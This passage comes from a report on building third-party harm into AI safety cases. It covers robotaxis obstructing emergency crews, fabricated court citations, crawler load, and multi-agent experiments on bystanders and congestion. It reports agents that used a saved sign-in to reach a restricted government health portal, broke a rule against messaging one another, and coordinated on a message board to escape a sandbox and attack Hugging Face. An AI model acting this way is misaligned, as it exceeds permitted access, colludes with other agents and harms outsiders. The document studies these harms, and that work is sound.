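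The tariff assigns responsibility for unused capacity without anyone having to decide which computers run AI. It does less about price rises caused by actual demand. The state regulator would be the natural body to take responsibility for the total of those rises, because it can require figures from the power company and every data centre. An AI developer's safety case could then report the electricity the developer uses in the area and the share of the increase that the regulator assigns to it.

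## Measuring the burden on public services

A power company can meter the electricity that data centres use, but most public services have no equivalent measure of the demand that AI systems place on them. This demand can burden a fire brigade, a court or a free online encyclopedia even if it loses no equipment or staff, because an hour spent on one demand is not available for another. Other people then wait longer, and they rarely find out why.

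### What to measure

The simplest measure is the staff hours a system takes up. If home assistants make 60 needless two-minute calls to a fire brigade's control room one night, they use two hours of staff time. Those calls might delay nobody on a quiet night but could hold up hundreds of callers during a storm, so a drafter also needs to measure how much longer other people waited because of them.

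Delay figures leave out people who gave up and work the service dropped to deal with the extra load. These displaced requests are hard to count because a control room has no record of a caller who never got through.

Harm caused by delay, such as a death because an ambulance came late, matters most but is the hardest to establish, since the patient might have died anyway. If a safety case included only proven harm of this kind, it would usually show none, so it is better to report all four measures and say which are estimates.

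### A queue at one desk

Suppose one clerk at a public desk can handle ten cases an hour. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others, but the average is six minutes. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time a person spends there, including the time with the clerk:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At eight arrivals an hour, this is 1/(10 − 8) = half an hour. The last column of the table shows the extra waiting that one more case causes for everyone else, which is arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)².

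| Arrivals an hour | Mean time in the system | People at the desk, on average | Extra waiting for others from one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 2 hours |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 9 | 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 120 minutes | 19 | 38 hours |

One more case takes six minutes of the clerk's time in every row. A developer who reported only staff time would therefore give the same figure for a quiet desk and a nearly full one, although an extra case at the nearly full desk causes 190 times as much waiting for other people. At more than ten arrivals an hour there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing until people give up or the desk closes.

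The formula also makes it hard to say how much of the delay one system caused. Suppose the public brings eight cases an hour, then System A adds one case an hour and System B adds half a case. Together they raise the average time by 90 minutes, from 30 to 120. If A comes first, it adds 30 minutes and B adds 60. If B comes first, it adds 10 minutes and A adds 80.

| | Minutes added if counted first | Minutes added if counted last | Average of the two |
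|---|---|---|---|
| System A (1 case an hour) | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| System B (half a case an hour) | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Sum | 40 | 140 | 90 |

If each developer measures the delay its system would cause without the other, the two reports add up to 40 minutes and leave 50 minutes of the actual delay unattributed. If each measures how much delay would disappear if it alone withdrew, the reports add up to 140 minutes, which exceeds the actual total of 90. Averaging each developer's figures over both orders of arrival gives shares that add up to the actual total. This average is called the Shapley value, and it seems a reasonable way to divide responsibility after the fact. For a developer deciding whether to launch now, the right figure is the one for arriving last, because the other system's load is already there.

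The calculation treats the public's eight cases as the baseline and attributes none of the delay to them. This choice is as much moral as mathematical. The desk exists to serve those people, so it seems right to measure how much the other systems add to their wait.

Real services differ from this desk. The formula gives a long-run average, and a desk that clears its queue every evening would have shorter waits at 9.5 arrivals an hour. Several clerks who share one queue also cope better than one. Emergency services take the most urgent calls first, which shifts much of the delay to less urgent callers. In all these cases, extra load still does the most harm when the service is already busy.

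### Robotaxis and emergency crews in San Francisco

San Francisco has the best records of an AI system obstructing a public service. In April 2022, an officer in the city's fire department foresaw that two driverless cars could block a fire engine by waiting side by side at a red light, because neither would cross it to let the engine through. By August 2023, the department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The two companies then operating, Waymo and Cruise, did not disclose their own counts.

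Some of these delays were short but badly timed. Mission Local (2023) reported two of them at the same fire station that June. In the first, a Waymo car delayed an engine leaving for a serious emergency by more than two minutes. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the engine for more than eight minutes. KALW (2023) broadcast the fire chief's complaint that it was not her department's job to "babysit" the cars.

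A much larger test came on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area and told the state regulator that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not go on without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. Its account also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, about two per car.

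*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city's own records for the first three of the four measures. The agency filed the comments on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Measure | What the city recorded on 20 December |
|---|---|
| Staff hours | 2 hours 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, plus time spent moving cars in at least four incidents |
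| Added delay | 40 minutes for an ambulance and 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle |
| Requests displaced | Firefighters at the burning substation moved a robotaxi instead of doing their assigned work |
| Harm from delay | None reported |

Two and a half hours on the telephone would be too little to notice in a city's annual accounts, but the dispatchers had little time to spare that day because 911 operators took 3,978 calls, against an average of 2,785. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo, mostly on hold. The city thinks its records greatly understate the interference, because staff put their work ahead of reporting it.

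SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of the power outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and the agency accepts that it cannot neatly separate the effects of the outage from those of the cars. The number of incidents blamed on the cars depends on whether they are counted before or after the outage. The fleet caused six reported incidents on an ordinary Saturday, but a similar fleet was involved in seven times as many once the outage had used up the city's spare capacity.

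Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. That evening they sent so many requests at once that Waymo's own staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road until someone answered. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, though it is unclear how many of the cars run at once.

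A ratio like that can work well when cars need help at different times, but it fails when one cause makes them all need help at once. This is the problem of common failures again, except that here each car was behaving as designed. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

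Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the cars already in the road, and most of the reports came between six and eight. The company has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they request fewer checks. At a hearing in March 2026 it apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. There had also been a warning before December. During an emergency the previous June, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, before a text from the mayor got a response.

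Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The same month, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (quoted in NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" (Axios, *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026).

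It is difficult to tell whether the problem is getting better or worse. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), a fire department spokesman cited 31 internal reports but did not say what period they covered, so the two counts cannot be compared: these 31 and the 50 from 2023. In the same story, the mayor says there have been improvements over the past couple of years.

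Lawmakers have mostly responded by limiting companies' response times. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028, adds fines of up to $10,000 for a car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies will also have to track their response times and report them every quarter, which would give drafters the delay figures they now lack. But 30 minutes is a long time to delay an ambulance, and both fire station delays in June 2023 were far shorter.

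A safety case limited to users would have missed nearly all of this burden, because a passenger in a stalled taxi is usually safe. A case limited to physical injury could have counted the 40-minute delay only with proof that it hurt whoever was waiting for the ambulance, and the city's filing contains none.

The best argument for Waymo is that its lower rate of injury crashes means fewer calls for the same fire and ambulance crews. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that compares this benefit with the new disruption.

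A safety case should count the benefit, but subtracting the staff hours saved from the staff hours added would overstate it. The avoided crashes are spread over the year, including many quiet hours, while the stalled cars in December came when the city was already overloaded. At the desk, avoiding a case when five arrive an hour reduces other people's total waiting time by 12 minutes, while adding one when 9.5 arrive an hour increases it by 38 hours. An emergency service has far more staff than one desk and would not have the same ratio, but a developer who wants credit for avoided calls should still show how many there would have been and when they would have come.

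### Invented cases in court filings

AI-generated legal citations burden courts because they take much longer to check than to generate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions, and then the court did too. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and said the harms included the other side's wasted money and the court time taken from other work.

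In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. If it takes 15 minutes (an invented figure) to confirm that a case is not in any law report, checking those 18 would have taken someone four and a half hours.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 500 decisions by November 2025. These are spread over many countries and make up a tiny share of all court business, so the recorded burden on any one court is small. However, the database includes only cases where a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it. It also leaves out the time lawyers now spend checking opponents' citations that turn out to be genuine.

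A safety case limited to users would have included part of the harm here, because the lawyers who relied on ChatGPT paid the fine, but it would have left out the judge's time and the delay for people whose cases were next. A safety case limited to physical injury would have included none of this harm.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and since October 2025 its usage policies have prohibited tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Courts have also held whoever signs a filing responsible for it. That rule is fair for lawyers, who have a duty to check what they submit, but it works less well for people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. Fines also do not recover the time the court has lost.

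Chatbots can also help courts, for example by helping someone who can't afford a lawyer write a claim that a clerk can follow on first reading. The same help may bring in people who would otherwise have given up, which lengthens the queue. Their claims shouldn't count as harm, because courts exist to hear them. A developer should therefore report the hours courts spend on invented citations as a burden, and exclude the hours spent on additional genuine cases.

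### Crawlers on Wikipedia and other public sites

AI developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to automated programs.

Crawlers put more load on Wikimedia than their number of visits suggests. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, but crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which it has to fetch from its main data centres. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, which is about 3.4 times as much of that traffic per page view as human readers.

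Readers usually don't notice the load from crawlers. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. The Foundation says its systems can normally handle such a surge, but crawlers had already raised the baseline. It counted crawler traffic last, as an addition to reader traffic, and so attributed the slowdown to crawlers. Counting crawler traffic first would put the blame on the video, but the Foundation's order seems fairer for a site that exists for its readers.

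Smaller sites are less able to absorb crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, said in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a single month and cost it more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. Read the Docs reported the bug to the crawler's operator and asked for repayment. When Read the Docs blocked the AI crawlers it could identify, its daily traffic for those files fell by about three-quarters.

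A safety case that covered only effects on users, or only injuries, would have missed the burden that crawlers placed on Wikimedia. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has no contact with Wikimedia's site, and a slow page doesn't injure anyone. A count of staff hours would have captured some of the burden, because Wikimedia's engineers had to keep blocking crawlers that threatened to slow the site for readers.

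Some AI companies now pay the Wikimedia Foundation for a separate supply of data, which takes load off the public site. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among these customers. Chatbots also bring Wikipedia's content to people who never visit the site, which serves the Foundation's aim of spreading knowledge. But human page views fell by about 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and the Foundation thinks AI answers are part of the reason. Fewer readers put less load on the servers, but the site depends on readers for donations and volunteer writers.

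## Testing agents that act in shared environments

The counts of stalled robotaxis, invented citations and crawler traffic all came after deployment. A safety case also needs evidence from before release of how an agent will affect other people on the same road, website or booking system. Two recent experiments tested for such effects in settings much simpler than a real street, one with a single assistant and the other with many agents.

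### An assistant that takes away a bystander's options

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that helps one user while a bystander moves around the same five-by-five grid, which contains walls and movable boxes. Simple programs play the user and the bystander. Each walks to a goal square, scores a point and gets a new goal. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training neither rewards nor penalises it for what happens to the bystander.

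The measure of harm is based on "empowerment", which is how much someone's actions affect what happens next:

E = I(the bystander's next H actions; the state after H steps)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Yang and colleagues looked three steps ahead, so H was 3. In a simpler example with H set to 1, the bystander picks at random among four moves that lead to four different squares, so E is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, those moves leave the bystander in place, and E falls to 1.5 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander, every move has the same result and E is zero.

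Adding up E over a whole run, with less weight on later steps, gives a total, J. The harm to the bystander is then:

D = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

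| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal and help reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the bottom row, the two assistants produced very different results when given the ability to freeze the bystander. The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant's objective already assumed a bystander who moves at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone. A reviewer who checked only permissions would have given both assistants the same rating.

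Whether a bystander counts as harmed also depends on the baseline. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user. This counts as disempowerment when the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, since that assistant would sometimes free the bystander. A drafter who used no assistant as the baseline would record no harm, because the bystander would stay trapped in that case too.

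Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored fewer points, and nobody knows the right weight to give each person. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which would be hard in a crowd.

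The 27–96% figure is a share of random layouts, so it doesn't measure how often or how badly an assistant would obstruct someone in a real building. The simulated bystander never learns to avoid the assistant, though a real person might. Losing options is also not always harmful. For example, a fence around a dangerous machine reduces a visitor's empowerment but makes the visitor safer.

### Fifty agents and two roads

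Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested what happens when many agents share something scarce. In each round, every commuter chooses one of two identical roads. The travel time in minutes on a road is:

20 + 80 × (share of commuters on that road)

Everyone takes 60 minutes if the commuters split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini played 60 rounds, with ten runs for each of four daily messages. Every agent could also see its own recent travel times.

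| Daily message | Median travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every round |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes | Switched often, but less in unison |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

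With the warning, most agents avoided the emptier road because each expected the others to crowd it. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, the trip took each of the 47 agents 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could have cut its own trip to 26.4 minutes by switching alone, but they rarely did, and the pattern lasted until the runs ended at round 100.

The effect depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted in the same direction, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their average times, and neither locked onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before choosing reduced the time under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. A developer therefore can't assume that a good result with one model will carry over to the next.

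People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. When given the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time.

Another 240 people then played in 24 mixed groups of 20, all with the warning.

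| Agents in the group | People in the group | Agents' average | People's average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 66.5 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 80.2 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The extra travel time fell on the agents. The people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and with 15 agents, the five people had trips about 16 minutes shorter than they would have had with an even split. If each agent had been choosing for a real commuter, that commuter would have lost time, but a safety case that counted only third parties, here the five people, would have shown a benefit.

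The five people could hardly have improved the group's result. With all 15 agents on one road, the best the people can do is take the empty one, so the agents' trip takes 80 minutes and theirs takes 40. The people also had another road available, whereas patients waiting for the only clinic in town would have no alternative.

The game does not include residents along the crowded road or an ambulance stuck in traffic, so it cannot show harm to anyone who isn't commuting. Feedback was immediate, and every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the overthinking. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups of different AI models, although a real road or market would probably have several.

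### Counts of real incidents

Reports of agents causing harm are becoming more common, but the counts don't show how often outsiders are the victims. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found 199 suitable incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers or results from companies' own evaluations.

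No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 harmful incidents. The agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The catalogue labels the type of harm but not whether the victim was a user. Some victims clearly were users, such as the person whose assistant deleted more than 200 of their emails. Others were third parties, including Hugging Face and the Australian government. The government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed its health portals. When Wang and colleagues recreated the Australian incident offline, current models used a saved sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

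The Hugging Face breach is also a real case of harm from interaction among agents. Wang and colleagues, drawing on an investigation by METR, recount that agents with an impossible task noticed other agents through a package repository inside OpenAI. One of them opened a message board and asked the others for help, which an agent tested alone could not have done. About 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined the attack.

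Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Half lacked a key they needed, and a configuration file mentioned a message board. Eleven of these 35 agents posted requests for a key. When the file listed a read-only mirror instead, no agent posted. In other runs, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though a rule forbade messages to other workers. No agent shared a key, because none that held one opened the board. The experiment did not test the original agents' escape from their sandbox, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test cannot reproduce.

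*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about agents. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. This percentage is a share of what people chose to publish. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

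Outsiders are easy to miss in incident records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that traditional security reporting is designed for cases in which an attacker harms a system's operator. In the Hugging Face breach, however, the operator's own agents harmed somebody else. *Whose Risks Count?* cites earlier research that found that the people harmed by AI are often third parties. It also found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

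### Whether the older criteria apply

F-N curves, divided risk budgets and limits on individual risk all depend on conditions that chemical plants mostly meet. The table scores three AI systems against seven of these conditions. The systems are a fleet of delivery robots that one company runs on city pavements, a purchasing agent that can buy from any online shop, and a population of agents from different firms that compete for appointments at one clinic. The scores are judgements about a typical system of each kind.

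| Condition | Delivery robots | Purchasing agent | Competing booking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded source | Yes | Partly | No |
| Known exposed population | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Countable event | Yes | Partly | No |
| Frequency per unit of activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent failures | Partly | No | No |
| Common unit of harm | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Traceable cause | Yes | Partly | No |

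A limit has to apply to a bounded source, meaning one whose extent an assessor can define. The robot company knows how many robots it has and where they go. The developer of the purchasing agent knows how many copies are running, but those copies can contact almost any shop in the world. At the clinic, agents from a new firm can arrive on any day.

Estimating individual risk requires a known exposed population. People who walk along the robots' routes are exposed to them, and a street sweeper is exposed more than most. The purchasing agent's logs list the shops it contacted but not the shoppers who found an item sold out. The clinic knows its registered patients but may never hear from people who gave up trying to book.

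An F-N curve is built from counts of separate accidents. A robot hitting someone is one accident, and so is a purchasing agent ordering 1,000 chairs by mistake. A few extra enquiries to a shop are harder to treat as an accident. Booking agents might cause only longer waits, with no moment when anything went wrong.

The robot company can report collisions per 1,000 kilometres, and the purchasing agent's developer can report wrong orders per 1,000 purchases, because both know their total activity. Kumar and colleagues' registry lacks that total. For booking agents, the harm from each booking depends on how many other agents are trying to book, so a rate measured in March may be useless by June.

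Robot failures are mostly independent because robots tend to meet pedestrians one at a time, although a faulty update could affect the whole fleet. Purchasing agents are more likely to act together because they react to the same prices. Reid and colleagues, in their framework for the Australian government, describe how one insurer's small price cut might make a large population of agents switch at once. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer. A developer who estimated only shared faults would miss this, because no agent is faulty.

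**Common unit of harm.** Injuries from robots can go on one scale, but a robot that blocks a dropped kerb and makes a wheelchair user turn back does a different kind of harm. Yang and colleagues' measure could describe that loss in bits, but nobody has a way to convert between bits and broken legs. A purchasing agent can make outsiders lose both money and time. The clinic has the simplest unit, days of waiting, although a week matters far more to someone who may have cancer.

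Harm from an online agent may be much harder for the victim to trace than harm from a robot, which is usually still on the pavement after a collision. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's service and slows it for everyone else. The affected firm can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. At the clinic, even a complete record of bookings might not show which firm caused a patient to miss out on an appointment.

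The older criteria therefore work reasonably well for collisions with delivery robots. For the purchasing agent, a developer could use a curve of financial losses and a limit for each affected firm, if its logs are good enough. For the booking agents, there would be almost nothing to measure against a separate limit on each firm's accidents. The clinic would have to track waiting times itself and set a limit for all the agents together.

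### Why separate tests miss the risk

Suppose a clinic releases 100 appointments each morning and 80 patients want one each. A firm offers a booking agent that reserves two appointments for its user and cancels one too late for anyone else to take it. If ten of the patients use the agent, it reserves 20 appointments for them and the other 70 patients book one each, for a total of 90. Every patient gets an appointment, and the firm truthfully reports no harm.

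Three more firms run the same test and also find no harm, so the total harm across the four separate tests is zero. But if all four firms then launch, their 40 users reserve 80 appointments. The other 40 patients compete for the remaining 20, so 20 of them get no appointment, while 40 reserved appointments go unused.

A cumulative assessment would catch this problem, because the four firms add ten unnecessary bookings each and the clinic has only 20 appointments to spare. But suppose the agents respond to the shortage by reserving three appointments each. They now try to book 120, take all 100, and leave none for the other 40 patients. An assessor who had measured ten unnecessary bookings per firm would get the wrong total, because that number rose when the other agents arrived.

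*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imagined case with restaurants. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems react to demand that isn't real. Every system does its job, yet hundreds of people cannot get dinner in a city full of empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues blame the usual practice of testing AI against a fixed world, which leaves out how restaurants and rival agents change their behaviour as the system being tested improves.

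In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents, giving some the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. The median time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned, and 95 with all 20 warned. If every five warnings had saved another six minutes, warning all 20 would have brought the time down to 47, which is impossible because even a perfect split takes 60.

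A more careful calculation by Ezaki and colleagues was also inaccurate. They combined the average behaviour of a fully warned group and a fully unwarned one, in proportion to the number of warned and unwarned agents. For five warned agents out of 20, this predicted a split of about 53% to 47% between the roads, but the observed split was closer to 64% to 36%. The agents behaved differently in a mixed group, so the developer would have had to test that mixture directly.

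### Testing populations and limiting agents

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations, varying the messages they receive and reporting the burden on each type of participant. Reporting each type separately matters for third parties because the overall average of 71 minutes hides the gap between 80 and 44 minutes. For the clinic, a developer would report waits separately for patients who use its agent, those who use another firm's and those who book for themselves.

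It is hard to find other agents to test against. When several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, Reid and colleagues suggest that the rules should require them all to join tests in a common sandbox. Otherwise, a developer can simulate the other agents, for example with copies of its own. Reid and colleagues accept that this is less realistic, and the differences between GPT, Claude and Gemini on the two roads show how misleading it could be. Test results also go out of date. In Reid and colleagues' example, a booking agent passes a test against a handful of others, but six months later it faces dozens with new strategies.

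Limits on what agents can do require less prediction. If the clinic's booking system allowed each patient only one live appointment, the 80 patients would take 80 of the 100 places, however many agents there were. Reid and colleagues list similar controls for shared platforms, such as quotas, compulsory delays before a transaction takes effect, and circuit breakers that slow or pause all agents when their total use passes a threshold. They advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents cannot exploit it. Secrecy would also make the threshold harder for a developer to cite in a safety case.

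These limits work best when the platform enforces them. If one firm voluntarily reserves a single appointment per user while its rivals reserve three, its users lose out and may switch to a rival. Instructions to the agent are also weak protection, since 39 agents posted on the message board despite the rule. Blocking their access to the board would have been safer.

A limit for each patient requires knowing who the patient is. A clinic has patient records, but many website operators can't tell whether 50 accounts belong to 50 people or to one. A cap on each agent would do little on a site like Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind its more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.

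The same gap makes actions hard to trace. Reid and colleagues propose linking each agent to a verified owner and keeping a shared log in which each organisation signs the record of what its agents did. The operator of the overloaded price service could then identify the responsible account, and a harmed outsider would have somewhere to complain. The log would not settle who was to blame at the clinic, because it would show four firms doing something that had been harmless when each did it alone.

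### Who answers for the mix

A developer can object that it has no control over which other agents share the environment. It cannot make rivals join a test or stop a new competitor from launching the day after its safety case is approved. This objection is strong on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues found that no organisation has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to halt a failure spreading across several platforms.

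This argument is weaker where somebody runs the shared environment. A clinic, for example, can set the rules for booking, require joint tests and turn away agents that refuse them. A developer's safety case could then rely on those rules if the clinic agrees to enforce them.

Even without an operator, a developer controls how its own agent behaves. A useful test is to suppose that everyone used that agent. If all 80 patients had the agent that reserves two appointments, their agents would try to book 160 appointments when only 100 are available. The developer can see that this would fail, and remove the second booking, without knowing anything about its rivals.

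The test can miss problems that appear only when different agents meet. It can also reject behaviour that is useful in small numbers, such as the warning that helped when only five of 20 agents received it. A developer should test several shares of the population, from a few users to all of them, and state the range in which the results were acceptable. The developer has no evidence above that range, so it would need to either run new tests or cap the number of agents it deploys.

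## Writing the third-party claims and checking them after deployment

Limits and test results are useful to a reviewer only once the drafter turns them into claims. A good third-party claim specifies who is at risk, what the harm is, the most harm the developer will accept, and the conditions and period for which the claim holds.

### Two published patterns

Drafters can start from a pattern, a general argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) contains one whose top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its purpose and setting. Under this pattern, a use is acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Separate parts of the argument cover benefits, harms, people's control over their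 own lives, and fairness.

The non-maleficence module covers harm, and its worked example is an imagined robotaxi service in a city centre. Six groups bear risk: passengers, other people in the area, workers who build and run the cars, the developer, the operator and the city council. For each group, the drafter lists the hazards, such as injury to pedestrians or loss of privacy for people the cars film. The drafter then estimates how likely and severe each hazard is, and shows how it will be monitored for as long as the service runs.

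The second group puts pedestrians, residents and local taxi drivers together, although pedestrians mainly risk injury and drivers mainly risk losing work. A drafter should give each of the three its own row. The fairness part adds a strict rule that no group may bear only risk. The taxi drivers might get retraining, for example, and if no such remedy is possible, the operator should not deploy the cars. Porter and colleagues accept that this is a higher standard than most proposed regulation sets. The rule seems too strict for very small risks, since nearly every useful product exposes somebody to a slight risk for no benefit. Porter and colleagues also leave open what limits to set on harms other than physical injury, so the drafter must find those elsewhere.

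Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place this ethical argument at the top of a larger one, above an argument about the whole system in its setting and arguments about the AI models inside it. (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) Habli and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI for focusing almost exclusively on large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities. This leaves major gaps in how safety cases cover the more immediate harm that general-purpose models can do inside ordinary products.

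One of their examples treats a burden on a public service as a safety hazard. A satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the fire services. A missed fire could kill people, so the system has to identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures. False alarms are dangerous too, because crews responding to one are unavailable for a real fire. The system must therefore raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month. Anyone can check this criterion, but it works only if the new system replaces the old one. If both ran and raised different false alarms, crews could get 104 a month while the new system met its requirement.

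### An agent that phones clinics

Suppose a company sells an agent that phones clinics to book appointments for its users. The agent runs on a language model that another firm developed and hosts. The company and its figures are invented, but similar products exist. *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can now phone American businesses for paying subscribers, and warns that such agents could vastly increase the number of calls to services.

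The calls do not always go well. *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Meghan Joyce, whose company sells human help to the makers of agents, as saying that agents often get stuck on tasks that need a phone call, such as booking a doctor's appointment. *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유* (김, 2026), a Korean report, describes a recruiter's surprise at a call from a job applicant's AI assistant. Someone else who took such a call asked for the user to phone in person, but the assistant kept repeating its questions.

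The company's top claim might read:

> From January to June 2027, while the agent makes at most 4,000 bookings a week at the 200 listed clinics, it keeps harm to people and organisations that do not use it within the five limits below.

The table takes one row from the register for each exposed group.

| Who could be harmed | Limit | Evidence | Main assumption | Can the company support it alone? |
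|---|---|---|---|---|
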